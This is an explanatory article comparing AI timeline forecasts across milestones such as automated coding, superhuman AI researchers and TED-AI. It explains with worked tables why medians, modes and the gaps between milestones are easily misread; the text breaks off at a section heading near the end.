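# Comparing AI forecasts built on different milestones: automated coding, AGI and full research automation

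## What does a forecast date for powerful AI state?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some high level of ability or use. The practice is decades old. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas) would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Today researchers, company leaders and betting sites publish such dates, usually as a single year. Each date refers to a milestone, a defined level of AI ability or use, and forecasters choose different milestones. Some forecast when programming will be automated, and others when AI research or all human work will be. In conversation, people may call any of these "AGI" or "powerful AI".

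In the spring of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, forecast several milestones in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. One was AI research parity, roughly the point at which a leading AI company would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by firing all its human researchers. His median for this was early 2031, meaning he thought it as likely as not to arrive by then. When he applied the same test to the whole AI supply chain, from mines to chip factories, together with fighting wars, his median was late 2034. A journalist could accurately report either year as Greenblatt's date for powerful AI, although the first was a little under five years away when he made the forecasts and the second about eight and a half.

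The choice of milestone can also reverse which forecaster appears to expect powerful AI sooner. Greenblatt took the idea of parity from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and quoted Cotra's medians for comparison: early 2030 for research and mid-2032 for the supply chain (without the war-fighting). Cotra expected both milestones earlier than Greenblatt did. But comparing Greenblatt's research date with Cotra's supply-chain date makes Greenblatt appear to expect powerful AI more than a year sooner. Cotra had warned on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". Greenblatt's supply-chain date is nearly twice as far away as his research date.

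### One forecast, read two ways

A date like "early 2031" is based on an *arrival distribution*, which gives the forecaster's probability that AI will have reached the milestone by each possible date. Here are three invented distributions for the same milestone.

| By the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| 2028 | 30% | 5% | 5% |
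| 2029 | 42% | 20% | 8% |
| 2030 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 2035 | 70% | 95% | 20% |
| 2045 | 80% | 99% | 30% |
| 2060 | 90% | 99% | 36% |
| Ever | 95% | 100% | 40% |

Readers can look up a date in A's column to find the probability, or a probability to find the date. For example, A gives a 30% probability that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2028. The date by which the probability reaches a given level is a *percentile*, so A's 10th percentile is the end of 2027 and A's 30th is the end of 2028. The *median* is the 50th percentile, which for A is the end of 2030. The *mode* is the most likely date. A's mode is 2028, because A's probability rises by 20 points during that year, more than in any other. A still thinks it 70% likely that 2028 will end without the milestone.

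Greenblatt's research forecast allows both readings. The Redwood Research post gives a median of early 2031 for research parity and a 30% probability that it arrives by the end of 2028. A 30% chance within three years sounds more urgent than a median of 2031, but both are fair summaries of the same forecast. Someone deciding whether to prepare for an early arrival needs the 30% figure, which can't be worked out from the median alone. B, for example, has the same median as A but gives only a 5% probability by the end of 2028.

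A's column is also *right-skewed*, meaning it has a long tail of late dates. The 10th percentile comes three years before the median, and the 90th comes thirty years after it. Most serious AI forecasts have this shape because the milestone cannot arrive earlier than today, but many things could delay it for a long time. Chip production or investment could stop growing so fast, training data could run short, or current methods could turn out to lack something essential. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that builds quantitative forecasts of AI progress, gave a forecast for the full automation of coding with an especially long tail. Lifland's 10th percentile was mid-2027, the median was five years later, in mid-2032, and the 90th percentile was 2085, more than fifty years after the median.

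Small changes of opinion can move the late percentiles of a forecast by many years. A's probability rises by only ten points between 2045 and 2060, so a fairly minor change of mind could shift A's 90th percentile by a decade. Lifland's published figures show a similar effect. The AI Futures Project's model, run with Lifland's settings, gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. The project explains that Lifland then adjusted for possible mistakes in the model and a shortage of data, which moved the median by less than two years but the 90th percentile by 23. A late percentile is therefore too sensitive to quote to the year, though it is still useful for showing that the forecast has a long tail.

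Some readers have confused the mode of a forecast with its median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving within a few years, and many readers took the title for a prediction. In November 2025 the team added a clarifying note to the page, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year at the time of publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". In a right-skewed distribution, the mode typically comes before the median, because probability is concentrated in the early years but much of it is spread over the long stretch that follows. A forecaster can therefore consistently name 2027 as the most likely year and think it more likely than not that 2027 will pass without the event.

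All of this assumes that a forecaster has one stable set of probabilities, which is often doubtful. In a 2023 survey, AI academics estimated the chance of an event by a given year in some questions, and the year when the chance would reach a given level in others. Anyone with a settled distribution would give matching answers, but the respondents' answers differed hugely with the form of the question. The AI Futures Project takes this as a sign that most experts have not thought much about the subject. That seems fair, and it also means that a survey median partly reflects how the organisers worded the question. Forecasts can also be unstable among people who think about little else. Greenblatt reported moving "a moderate amount" towards later dates in a single week, just from thinking about it more. A forecast of "early 2031" could shift in the same way.

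### Forecasts with no median

Forecaster C gives the milestone a 40% chance of ever arriving. C's column levels off at 40%, so it never reaches 50% and C has no median date. C has no average date either, because "never" can't be averaged with a year. The same is true of A, whose column includes a 5% chance that the milestone never arrives. C does have a date for every percentile below the 40th, so a forecaster who thinks the milestone will probably never arrive can still give it a 20% chance by 2035.

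If an interviewer asks C when the milestone will come, supposing it does, C could truthfully answer 2035, because half of C's 40% falls before the end of that year. A thinks the milestone is nearly certain to come eventually, and C thinks it probably won't. But printed next to A's median of 2030, C's answer would make C look like a mild sceptic who expects the same future five years later.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debated when AI systems could keep themselves going, and keep growing in number, if every human died. Cotra thinks that point is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never come. Lee therefore puts some probability on "never", but we can't tell from this whether it is more than half, in which case he would have no median year. Comparing a single year from each of them would miss most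 of their disagreement.

Many published dates also leave out futures in which governments or companies deliberately slow AI down. Greenblatt's numbers include ordinary regulation, but he thinks they mostly leave out aggressive attempts to halt progress, and he said this was possibly a mistake. A forecast that depends on an assumption, such as no deliberate slowdown, is a *conditional forecast*. If the forecaster thinks a long pause is likely, the date they expect could be much later than the one they publish.

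### Which milestone, and whose forecast?

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says that "different people are talking about different things" and lists events that a "timeline" may refer to. These range from the development of a system with particular abilities, through the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, to the death of everyone. The later events are consequences of powerful AI, and their dates depend on politics and luck as well as technology. Forecasters who publish numbers mostly predict what AI will be able to do, and their milestones fall into five families.

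Coding milestones are reached when AI can take over all the programming at an AI company. AI research milestones also require the judgement to choose experiments and learn from them. General cognitive milestones require AI to match people, or the best human experts, at virtually every kind of mental work. Labour milestones cover everything people do for a living, including physical work. Physical production milestones are reached when AI and robots can run the mines, power plants and factories that AI depends on.

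The people doing the forecasting differ as much as the milestones do:

- **Individuals** such as Greenblatt and Cotra publish personal probabilities, usually with reasons and often for several milestones at once.
- **Modelling groups** build a quantitative model and run it many times with different assumptions. The AI Futures Project is the best known, and its members publish both the model's output and their own overall views, which can differ by years, as Lifland's did.
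- **Expert surveys** collect short answers from large numbers of researchers. The 2023 survey produced a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on how the organisers defined the milestone.
- **Forecasting platforms** such as Metaculus and Manifold pool the predictions or bets of anyone who cares to take part. In December 2025 an aggregate of the two stood at 50% by 2030.
- **Company leaders** tend to give the earliest dates. At that time the boldest, at Anthropic and OpenAI, spoke of 2027 and 2028.

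These dates run from 2027 to 2116, a spread of 89 years. Two answers from a single survey account for 69 of those years, and the main difference between them was the definition, so the spread is a poor measure of how much the experts disagree. Some of the rest is surely disagreement about how fast AI will progress, but the dates alone don't show how much.

Forecasts also go out of date, and in 2026 this happened quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, after an investigation inside Anthropic, METR reported that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, by then mostly because AI was doing so much of the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the finding, taken naively, pointed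 to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected. Greenblatt's dates of early 2031 and late 2034 predate this news. They still show how changing the milestone changes a forecast, but not what he would forecast now.

Days after the METR report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, assuming that no one deliberately slows development substantially. Kokotajlo, until then the most bullish of them, had given an AI able to replace all human AI researchers a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, a median at the end of 2028. Now all of them thought it would likely arrive in 2027. For AI that can do all white-collar work, they instead gave a probability of 35–65% before 2028. The median would fall before the end of 2027 if the probability is 65%, but at some unspecified later date if it is 35%. Mowshowitz, commenting on the update,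 put the chance of the AI researcher arriving in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He and the AI Futures Project may be only a few percentage points apart, but a report of medians would give 2027 for the Project and a later year for him.

A reader who follows this subject usually has a date for one milestone and wants a date for another. For example, they may have seen Kokotajlo's spring median of mid-2028 for coding and want to know when to expect AI that does AI research unaided, or machines that can do every job. Adding a few years based on the difference between another forecaster's medians may give the wrong date. Greenblatt cautioned that such a difference overstates the typical wait even between two of his own milestones.

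## How do the definitions of automated coding, research automation and AGI differ?

Forecasters sometimes use the same name for different events. In her January forecast, Cotra (2026) counted AI research as "fully automated" even if a company would lose almost a quarter of its speed by firing its technical staff. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research post, used the term for a company that would lose only about a twentieth. Most milestones for coding and research depend on a similar thought experiment, in which either the people or the AIs are removed and the work has to continue without them. The details of the experiment determine how hard the milestone is to reach.

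### Automated coding

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. It defines this as an AI system that codes so fast and runs so efficiently that an AI company could use 5% of its computing power, or "compute", to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers, for example, would need to be able to run 6,000 agents that each take, on average, one day to do coding work that takes its best engineer 30 days. The agents must be able to code in any researcher's speciality, but they don't have to decide which experiments are worth coding.

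An AI that wrote code as well as the best engineer, at the same speed and cost, would therefore not be a superhuman coder. Lifland estimated that getting from there to the required speed and cost would take about seven months at 2024's rate of progress, with an 80% range from one month to four years, so this requirement could delay the milestone by years.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project switched to a milestone with a weaker efficiency requirement, the Automated Coder (AC). It described an AC as an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding, "replacing the project's entire coding staff". In April 2026 it instead described the milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

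These tests sound very different. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI would make engineers about 20 times as fast by the time AC arrives. Suppose a company's engineers code at speed 1 without AI and speed 20 with it, while the AIs alone code at speed 2. The company passes the April test because it would rather keep the AIs, at speed 2, than the engineers, at speed 1. But laying off the engineers would slow its coding by 90%, which hardly anyone would describe as replacing them. To replace them in the ordinary sense, the AIs alone would have to reach a speed near 20.

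A footnote to the December announcement strongly suggests that the AI Futures Project had not lowered the bar for an AC. It gives the precise test used in the project's model: an AC, placed in the company as it is today, would be as productive on its own as the human coders would be without any AI. That is speed 1 in the example, the same as in April. The new description was closer to what the model had been calculating all along.

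The two versions still differ slightly. The footnote limits the AIs to 5% of the company's compute, while the April wording sets no limit. The footnote also compares only output, whereas a company choosing between its engineers and its AIs would consider wages and the risks of such a sudden change. Finally, the April test concerns the engineers the company employs when AC arrives. By then, they may be out of practice at working without AI and have to work on software that AIs wrote, which would make them easier to beat than today's engineers. The tests are probably about equally demanding, and both are much easier to meet than "replacing the entire coding staff" suggests.

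### Why coding is only part of research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides AI research between two kinds of job. Research engineers write the code for experiments, fix bugs, monitor training runs and collect data. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get compute. An automated coder (AC) would take over much of the engineers' work but little of the scientists'.

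The work that people still do limits how much automation can speed up a project. If a project spends half its time on coding and AI makes the coding instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Compute is another limit, because faster coding doesn't supply more chips. A company that can prepare ten times as many experiments, but can run only a tenth of them, has to choose the most useful ones. In the AI Futures Project's model, better coding eventually adds less and less for this reason. Further progress then depends mostly on "research taste", meaning skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

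Greenblatt's own tests, described in the Redwood Research post, showed a large difference between AI agents' coding and research skills in early 2026. He gave agents two huge software projects whose results were easy to check, and they did what he judged to be three to twelve months of useful work. On an AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimised well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. This was a single, hard research task, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

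The difference may also have shrunk since then. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, reported by Lifland and colleagues, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. But those tasks had checkable answers, and Greenblatt found AI strongest where results are easy to check. In January, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for proposing experiments or setting research direction. They warned that data on these skills might appear only shortly before full automation.

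People disagree about how much research needs good taste. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 455* that many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, would take a person only a few hours. He thinks AI can now do such tasks. Greenblatt partly agrees. As he understands it, a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would greatly speed up that progress. If so, automated coding could make AI research much faster while people still supplied many of the ideas.

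### Automated research

The AI Futures Project's milestone for this harder step is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which must meet the standard for an AC and also have excellent research taste. According to the project's December footnotes, its taste must match that of a human research staff whose members are all as skilled as the company's top researcher. It may use 1% of the company's compute for this. The allowance for coding is larger, at 5%, because companies currently spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments. An earlier version also required the AIs to match a team of top researchers who were 30 times as numerous and 30 times as fast, but the project dropped that requirement.

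In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues described SAR more simply, as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This resembles the April description of AC, but the human team is much stronger. That team is also slightly stronger than the one in the December footnote, where the standard was the best researcher at one company.

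Cotra's "full automation of AI R&D" compares the AIs with the company as it actually runs, with people and AIs working together. The leading AI company meets this definition if firing all its technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. Cotra expected that people at such a company would still set broad goals, each amounting to several years of work for one person, and that teams of thousands of agents would run the experiments. Greenblatt's version allows a slowdown of only about 5%, which leaves the human researchers very little to contribute.

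### Removing the people or removing the machines

In April, Cotra called the 25% threshold "pretty arbitrary" and proposed a more systematic set of milestones in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), which begins with the example of farming. If every farmer stopped work, output would fall by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle, just as ploughs would have a thousand years ago. If farmers instead lost all their machines and had to work like medieval peasants, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because farming depends on people and machines working together, so a machine can be nearly indispensable and still be unable to do anything without people.

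Cotra's first milestone, *adequacy*, is the point at which AIs could make some progress without people, however slowly. At *parity*, removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the people. People may still be much better at important parts of the job, and the work could suffer badly without them. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached that point. A person teamed with a chess computer can avoid doing harm by always deferring to it, but supporting that person still costs money.

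Parity uses the same comparison as the April description of AC, but for a different kind of work. Greenblatt uses 2020's AI as the baseline, but this should make little difference because AI contributed so little to research then.

We can put all these tests for AI research on one scale by imagining a company whose researchers make progress at speed 1 without AI and at speed 5 with it. A team of the world's best researchers would reach speed 2 without AI.

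| Speed of the AIs working alone | Milestone reached |
| --- | --- |
| Anything above 0 | Adequacy |
| Above 1 | Parity |
| Above 2 | SAR, roughly |
| Above 3.75 | Full automation, by Cotra's 25% test |
| About 4.75 | Full automation, by Greenblatt's 5% test |
| Above 5 | Supremacy |

At parity, this company would lose almost 80% of its speed if it fired its researchers. SAR's place in the table depends on the invented numbers. If AI only doubled the researchers' speed, from 1 to 2, the 25% test would require the AIs to reach a speed of 1.5 on their own. A SAR would still have to reach 2, so it would be the harder milestone.

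Adequacy is the hardest of these milestones to observe because, as Cotra points out, no company would hand its research over to AIs that could barely keep it going. Cotra's best guess in April was that AIs given that job would get stuck within weeks, but Cotra would not have been "totally shocked" to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy.

The other three of Cotra's six milestones apply the same thresholds to AI production, the whole supply chain behind AI. These milestones also require robots or other machinery, and skills such as mining and electrical engineering, whereas an AI could be a SAR without being able to do physical work. Cotra thinks production supremacy would make people useless for almost any physical goal whose success an outsider could judge, such as launching something into space.

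Cotra warns that a new definition can double or triple a short median forecast, and Cotra's own rough guesses in April are consistent with this. They put research adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The wait for parity is then about twice as long as the wait for adequacy, and the wait for supremacy about two and a half times as long, even though the kind of work is the same. The same three extra years would hardly change a forecast that powerful AI is forty years away.

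Some changes of definition matter much less. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of research parity by the end of 2028, and perhaps 26% for full automation as defined by the 5% test. In the invented company, the AIs would have to become almost five times as fast to go from parity to full automation. These probabilities are so close that he must expect AIs to make most of that progress quickly, at least if they reach parity early.

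### General ability

The AI Futures Project uses Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in place of the vague term AGI. TED-AI usually means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For its model, the AI Futures Project uses a more exact definition, under which an AI with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare must then be able to automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States today. It does not have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI compute.

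The exact test may be easier to pass than the description suggests. Most people with remote jobs aren't top experts, so the work of the best scientists could fall within the 5% that the AI is allowed to miss. Greenblatt had the same worry, and in his own forecast for TED-AI he added that anyone hiring for important research, apart from physical lab work, must prefer the AI to the top human expert. Cotra's version is stricter still, requiring the AI to achieve ambitious long-term goals in any field better than the world's leading expert, at similar speed and cost. For example, it would be a better physicist than Einstein and a better statesman than Kissinger.

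Such distinctions affect forecasts even when one person makes them all on the same day. In January, Cotra gave full automation of AI research a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, TED-AI a 5% chance, and AI that could survive and multiply without humans a 2.5% chance.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has two well-known questions on AGI, and they work quite differently. Each has a list of tests that a single AI system must pass. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires a system to:

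- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation, at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver award;
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences that require common sense to interpret;
- do as well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, as a student at the 75th percentile;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

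A LessWrong contributor argued in *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail.

The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can use images and audio as well as text. It must also control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions. It has to average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Manifold's betting market of the same name uses the same criteria.

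The table compares these definitions. Academic surveys also use high-level machine intelligence, which covers all tasks, and the full automation of labour, which covers all occupations.

| Milestone | Domain | Threshold | Human comparator | Cost and speed | Internal or public test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | Coding for AI research | 30 times as many agents as engineers | The company's best engineer | 5% of compute; 30 times the speed | Internal |
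| AC | Coding at the leading AI company | AIs alone match human coders alone | The coding staff without AI | 5% of compute in the December version | Internal |
| SAR | All AI research | AIs alone match a team of top researchers | The best researchers, without AI | 1% of compute for research taste, 5% for coding | Internal |
| Full automation (Cotra) | AI research | Firing technical staff slows progress by under 25% | The actual staff, working with AI | No limit given | Internal |
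| Full automation (Greenblatt) | AI research | Firing all humans slows progress by about 5% | The actual staff, working with AI | No limit given | Internal |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Can automate 95% of US remote jobs | Top experts in the description, ordinary workers in the test | Any 10% of the jobs on half of US AI compute | Hypothetical; covers the whole economy |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Conversation, common sense, maths, one game | Passes all four tests | A typical college-educated person | Under 100 hours of play for the game | Public |
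| General AI (Metaculus) | Conversation, robotics, exams, programming | Passes all four tests | At least some humans can pass each test | No cost limit given | Public |

Outsiders can check the answers to the Metaculus questions. No company will fire its engineers to find out whether it has an AC, so people will have to estimate when it first had one, probably using information that only the company has. But a public test can give a date later than when an AI first had the relevant abilities. The second Metaculus question asks when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so an AI that a company keeps secret doesn't count. An AI that can do all of AI research but has never built the model car doesn't count either. A system could also pass every Metaculus test and still be too slow or expensive to replace anyone at work.

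### Anthropic's figures for code and research

In autumn 2026 Anthropic published two figures that readers could easily mistake for milestones. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

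The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes doesn't show that Anthropic has an Automated Coder. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, and the share doesn't measure how well Claude would manage without them. The share can also rise without any engineer writing less code. Infobae reported that in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, so an engineer who still typed as much as in 2024 would have typed only about 2% of that code.

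Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding are more relevant to AC. Lifland and colleagues reported that Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at a factor of about four in an internal survey in April, and that Kokotajlo's median estimate in August was a factor of two. Both are far below the factor of 20 that Kokotajlo associates with AC. But they may already be too low, given the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in November.

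Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of research work depends on what "lead" means. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it. At level 4, AI "leads", which means it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. AI works with little or no human involvement only at level 5. Anthropic also described the work Claude led as supervised by humans, so the 26% includes work that might go wrong without supervision. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

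AI can still speed up research a lot at this stage. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and given no help with the rest, the work would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's November report that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Either Claude also helped considerably with work it didn't lead, or its share had grown since August.

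The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is better evidence about the future than the 26% figure is about the present. Anthropic also published a chart showing how many of its research tasks had reached each level of automation. Lifland and colleagues extended those trends, without allowing for any further acceleration from automation, and got a date of late 2027 for SAR.

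## Why does the gap between two milestones depend on the percentile?

A forecaster can be 80% sure that AGI will arrive exactly one year after automated coding and still have medians for the two milestones that are more than four years apart. Adding the typical wait to the median for automated coding can therefore give the wrong median for AGI. Many people do something like this in their heads, and Eli Lifland did it in April 2025. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, the coding milestone behind *AI 2027*, was 2030, so Lifland added a year and got a median of 2031 for AGI.

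Suppose the first invented forecaster in the opening section's table, whose median was the end of 2030, was predicting the full automation of coding. The forecaster also thinks that, whenever that happens, there is an 80% chance that AGI will follow exactly one year later and a 20% chance that it will follow exactly ten years later.

The AGI median is early 2035, whereas Lifland's shortcut would put it at the end of 2031 because the median wait is one year. AGI can arrive by the end of 2031 only if coding automation comes by the end of 2030, which has a 50% chance, and the wait is the short one, which has an 80% chance. The chance of both is 40%. For AGI to reach 50%, the probability of coding automation must have reached 62.5% a year earlier, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. After 2030 this forecaster's probability of coding automation rises by only four percentage points a year, so it reaches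 62.5% in early 2034, and AGI reaches 50% a year later.

The same calculation at other percentiles gives quite different answers. (It assumes that the probability rises evenly between the dates the forecaster gave.)

| Percentile | Coding automation | AGI | Years between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10th | End of 2027 | Early 2029 | 1.1 |
| 30th | End of 2028 | Mid-2030 | 1.6 |
| 50th | End of 2030 | Early 2035 | 4.1 |
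| 70th | End of 2035 | Mid-2041 | 5.5 |
| 85th | Mid-2053 | Early 2056 | 2.8 |

The gap varies by percentile because the probability of coding automation rises at different rates over time, while the forecaster's belief about the wait is the same in every row. Near the 10th percentile, the probability rises by 20 points a year, so a few extra weeks make up for the chance of a long wait. Around the median, the chance of a long wait removes probability that built up quickly before 2030, and only the slower growth after 2030 can make up that loss. By the 2050s, the probability has been rising slowly for decades, and the gap settles at 2.8 years, the average wait.

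In many AI forecasts, the cumulative probability rises steeply for a few years and then slowly for a long time. If the slowdown starts near the median, as it does here, the median is one of the worst percentiles at which to add a typical wait to the earlier milestone's date, even though it is the percentile usually quoted.

### Differences of percentiles and percentiles of the gap

Some notation helps from here on. Let A be the date of the earlier milestone, B the date of the later one, and G the gap between them, so that G = B − A. All three are uncertain. Write Q_A(p) for the date by which the forecaster gives the earlier milestone a probability of p, and Q_B(p) for the same thing with the later milestone. Readers who have both arrival distributions can calculate the difference

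d(p) = Q_B(p) − Q_A(p)

for any percentile they like. At p = 50%, this is the difference of medians.

People usually want to know how long the world will wait between the two events, and the percentiles of the gap G show this. d(p) doesn't, because it compares different futures. In the example above, half of all possible futures have coding automation by the end of 2030, and half have AGI by early 2035, but these aren't the same half. Some futures have early coding automation and then a ten-year wait. This forecaster expects a wait of either one year or ten, so the 4.1 years in the table doesn't match any wait in the forecast.

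B equals A plus G in every possible future, so if the means are finite, the mean of B is the mean of A plus the mean of G. Unlike the corresponding sum for percentiles, this holds however strongly the gap depends on the first date. The mean of a distribution is the average of all its percentiles, so d(p) averaged over every percentile from 0 to 100 is the mean gap. If d(p) is above the mean gap at some percentiles, it must be below it at others.

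Forecasters can't publish a mean arrival date if they give a milestone some chance of never arriving. For everyone else, the mean depends heavily on the latest dates in the forecast, which they have thought about least. In Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder (AC), published by the AI Futures Project, the median wait was about six and a half years and the 90th percentile was 2085. The last tenth of the distribution, all of it beyond 2085, therefore adds at least 5.9 years to the mean wait. If Lifland had put the 90th percentile at 2065, that minimum would fall by two years, and hardly anybody has firm opinions about the difference between 2065 and 2085.

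Subtracting works at every percentile if the later milestone always comes exactly four years after the earlier one, because the entire distribution then moves four years later and d(p) is four years everywhere. Anyone who adds a fixed number of years to a whole forecast is assuming a constant gap like this. It would be strange to believe this about AI, since it means being unsure by decades about when coding automation will come but certain about how long the next step will take.

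### An example with exact numbers

Suppose that A, counted in years from now, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of four years. This is the distribution of a wait for something that is equally likely to happen in the next month however long you have waited already. It is right-skewed, and its mathematics is easy. The chance of waiting longer than t years is e^(−t/4), so the percentiles are

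Q_A(p) = −4 ln(1 − p),

which gives a median of 4 ln 2, or about 2.8 years. Suppose also that the gap G follows the same distribution and doesn't depend on A at all. The chance that both milestones have arrived within t years is then

1 − (1 + t/4) e^(−t/4).

Setting this equal to 10%, 50% and 90% and solving for t numerically gives the percentiles of B.

| Years | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
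| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier milestone, A | 0.4 | 2.8 | 9.2 | 4 |
| Later milestone, B | 2.1 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 8 |
| Difference, d(p) | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 4 |
| Gap, G | 0.4 | 2.8 | 9.2 | 4 |

The difference between the two milestones' mean dates always equals the mean gap. The median dates, however, are 3.9 years apart, which is more than a year longer than the median gap, and there is about a 63% probability that the gap will be shorter than 3.9 years.

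The medians don't add up because a wait can exceed its median by more than it can fall short of it. Two median waits total 5.5 years, but the chance that both milestones have arrived by then is only 40%. Each wait is like a coin toss, equally likely to be shorter or longer than about 2.8 years. Both are shorter a quarter of the time, which puts the later milestone within 5.5 years, and both are longer another quarter of the time, which puts it beyond 5.5. In the remaining half, one wait is short and the other is long, and the result depends on which is further from 2.8 years. The short wait can be at most 2.8 years below the median, while the long one can be any amount above it, so the total exceeds 5.5 years in about 70% of these cases. If the distributions were symmetrical, that would happen in only half of these cases and the medians would add up exactly.

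The outer percentiles fail to add up for a different reason. Each wait has a 10% chance of lasting 0.4 years or less, but the chance that both are that short is only 1%. The 10th percentile of B therefore comes later than 0.8 years, the sum of the two 10th percentiles. Two extremely slow waits are just as unlikely, so the 90th percentile of B comes well before 18.4 years, the sum of the two 90th percentiles.

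As a result, d(p) ranges from 1.7 to 6.3 years, while the gap itself ranges from 0.4 to 9.2 years. The true gap would fall between the values of d at the 10th and 90th percentiles only about 45% of the time, so those values don't give an 80% range for it.

### When the gap depends on the first date

Contrary to the assumption used so far, Greenblatt thinks the gap between AI milestones is related to when the first one arrives. In the Redwood Research post, he wrote that an early arrival goes with faster progress afterwards, so if AI reached research parity in mid-2028, he would expect a shorter wait for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

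The extreme version of this belief is that the gap is always exactly as long as the wait for the first milestone. If parity takes ten years, the next step takes another ten. G still has the same distribution as before, with a mean of four years and a median of 2.8, but B is now twice A. Each of B's percentiles is double A's, so d(p) is 0.4 years at the 10th percentile, 2.8 at the median and 9.2 at the 90th, which are exactly the gap's own percentiles. The same would be true of distributions of any shape, as long as a later first date never means a shorter gap. The future at the 10th percentile for A is then also at the 10th percentile for G and B, so d(p) subtracts two dates from the same future.

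Real beliefs presumably lie between these extremes. As an intermediate case, suppose the gap equals the wait for the first milestone half the time and is independent of it the other half.

| How the gap relates to the first wait | d at the 10th percentile | d at the median | d at the 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always four years | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Unrelated | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
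| Equal half the time, otherwise unrelated | 0.9 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| Always equal | 0.4 | 2.8 | 9.2 |

The mean gap is four years in every row, so d(p) also averages four years over all percentiles. A stronger link makes d(p) smaller at the early percentiles and the median, and larger at the late ones. As the link gets stronger, the difference of medians becomes a better guide to the median gap, but adding a single number of years becomes a worse way to convert one forecast's dates into the other's. In the last row, the difference of medians is more than six times d(p) at the 10th percentile and less than a third of d(p) at the 90th.

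The table also shows that readers can learn little about the gap from the two arrival distributions alone. The typical gap is 2.8 years in each of the last three rows, but readers can't work that out from the medians without knowing how the forecaster thinks the two dates are linked.

### Greenblatt's 3.5 years and 1.75 years

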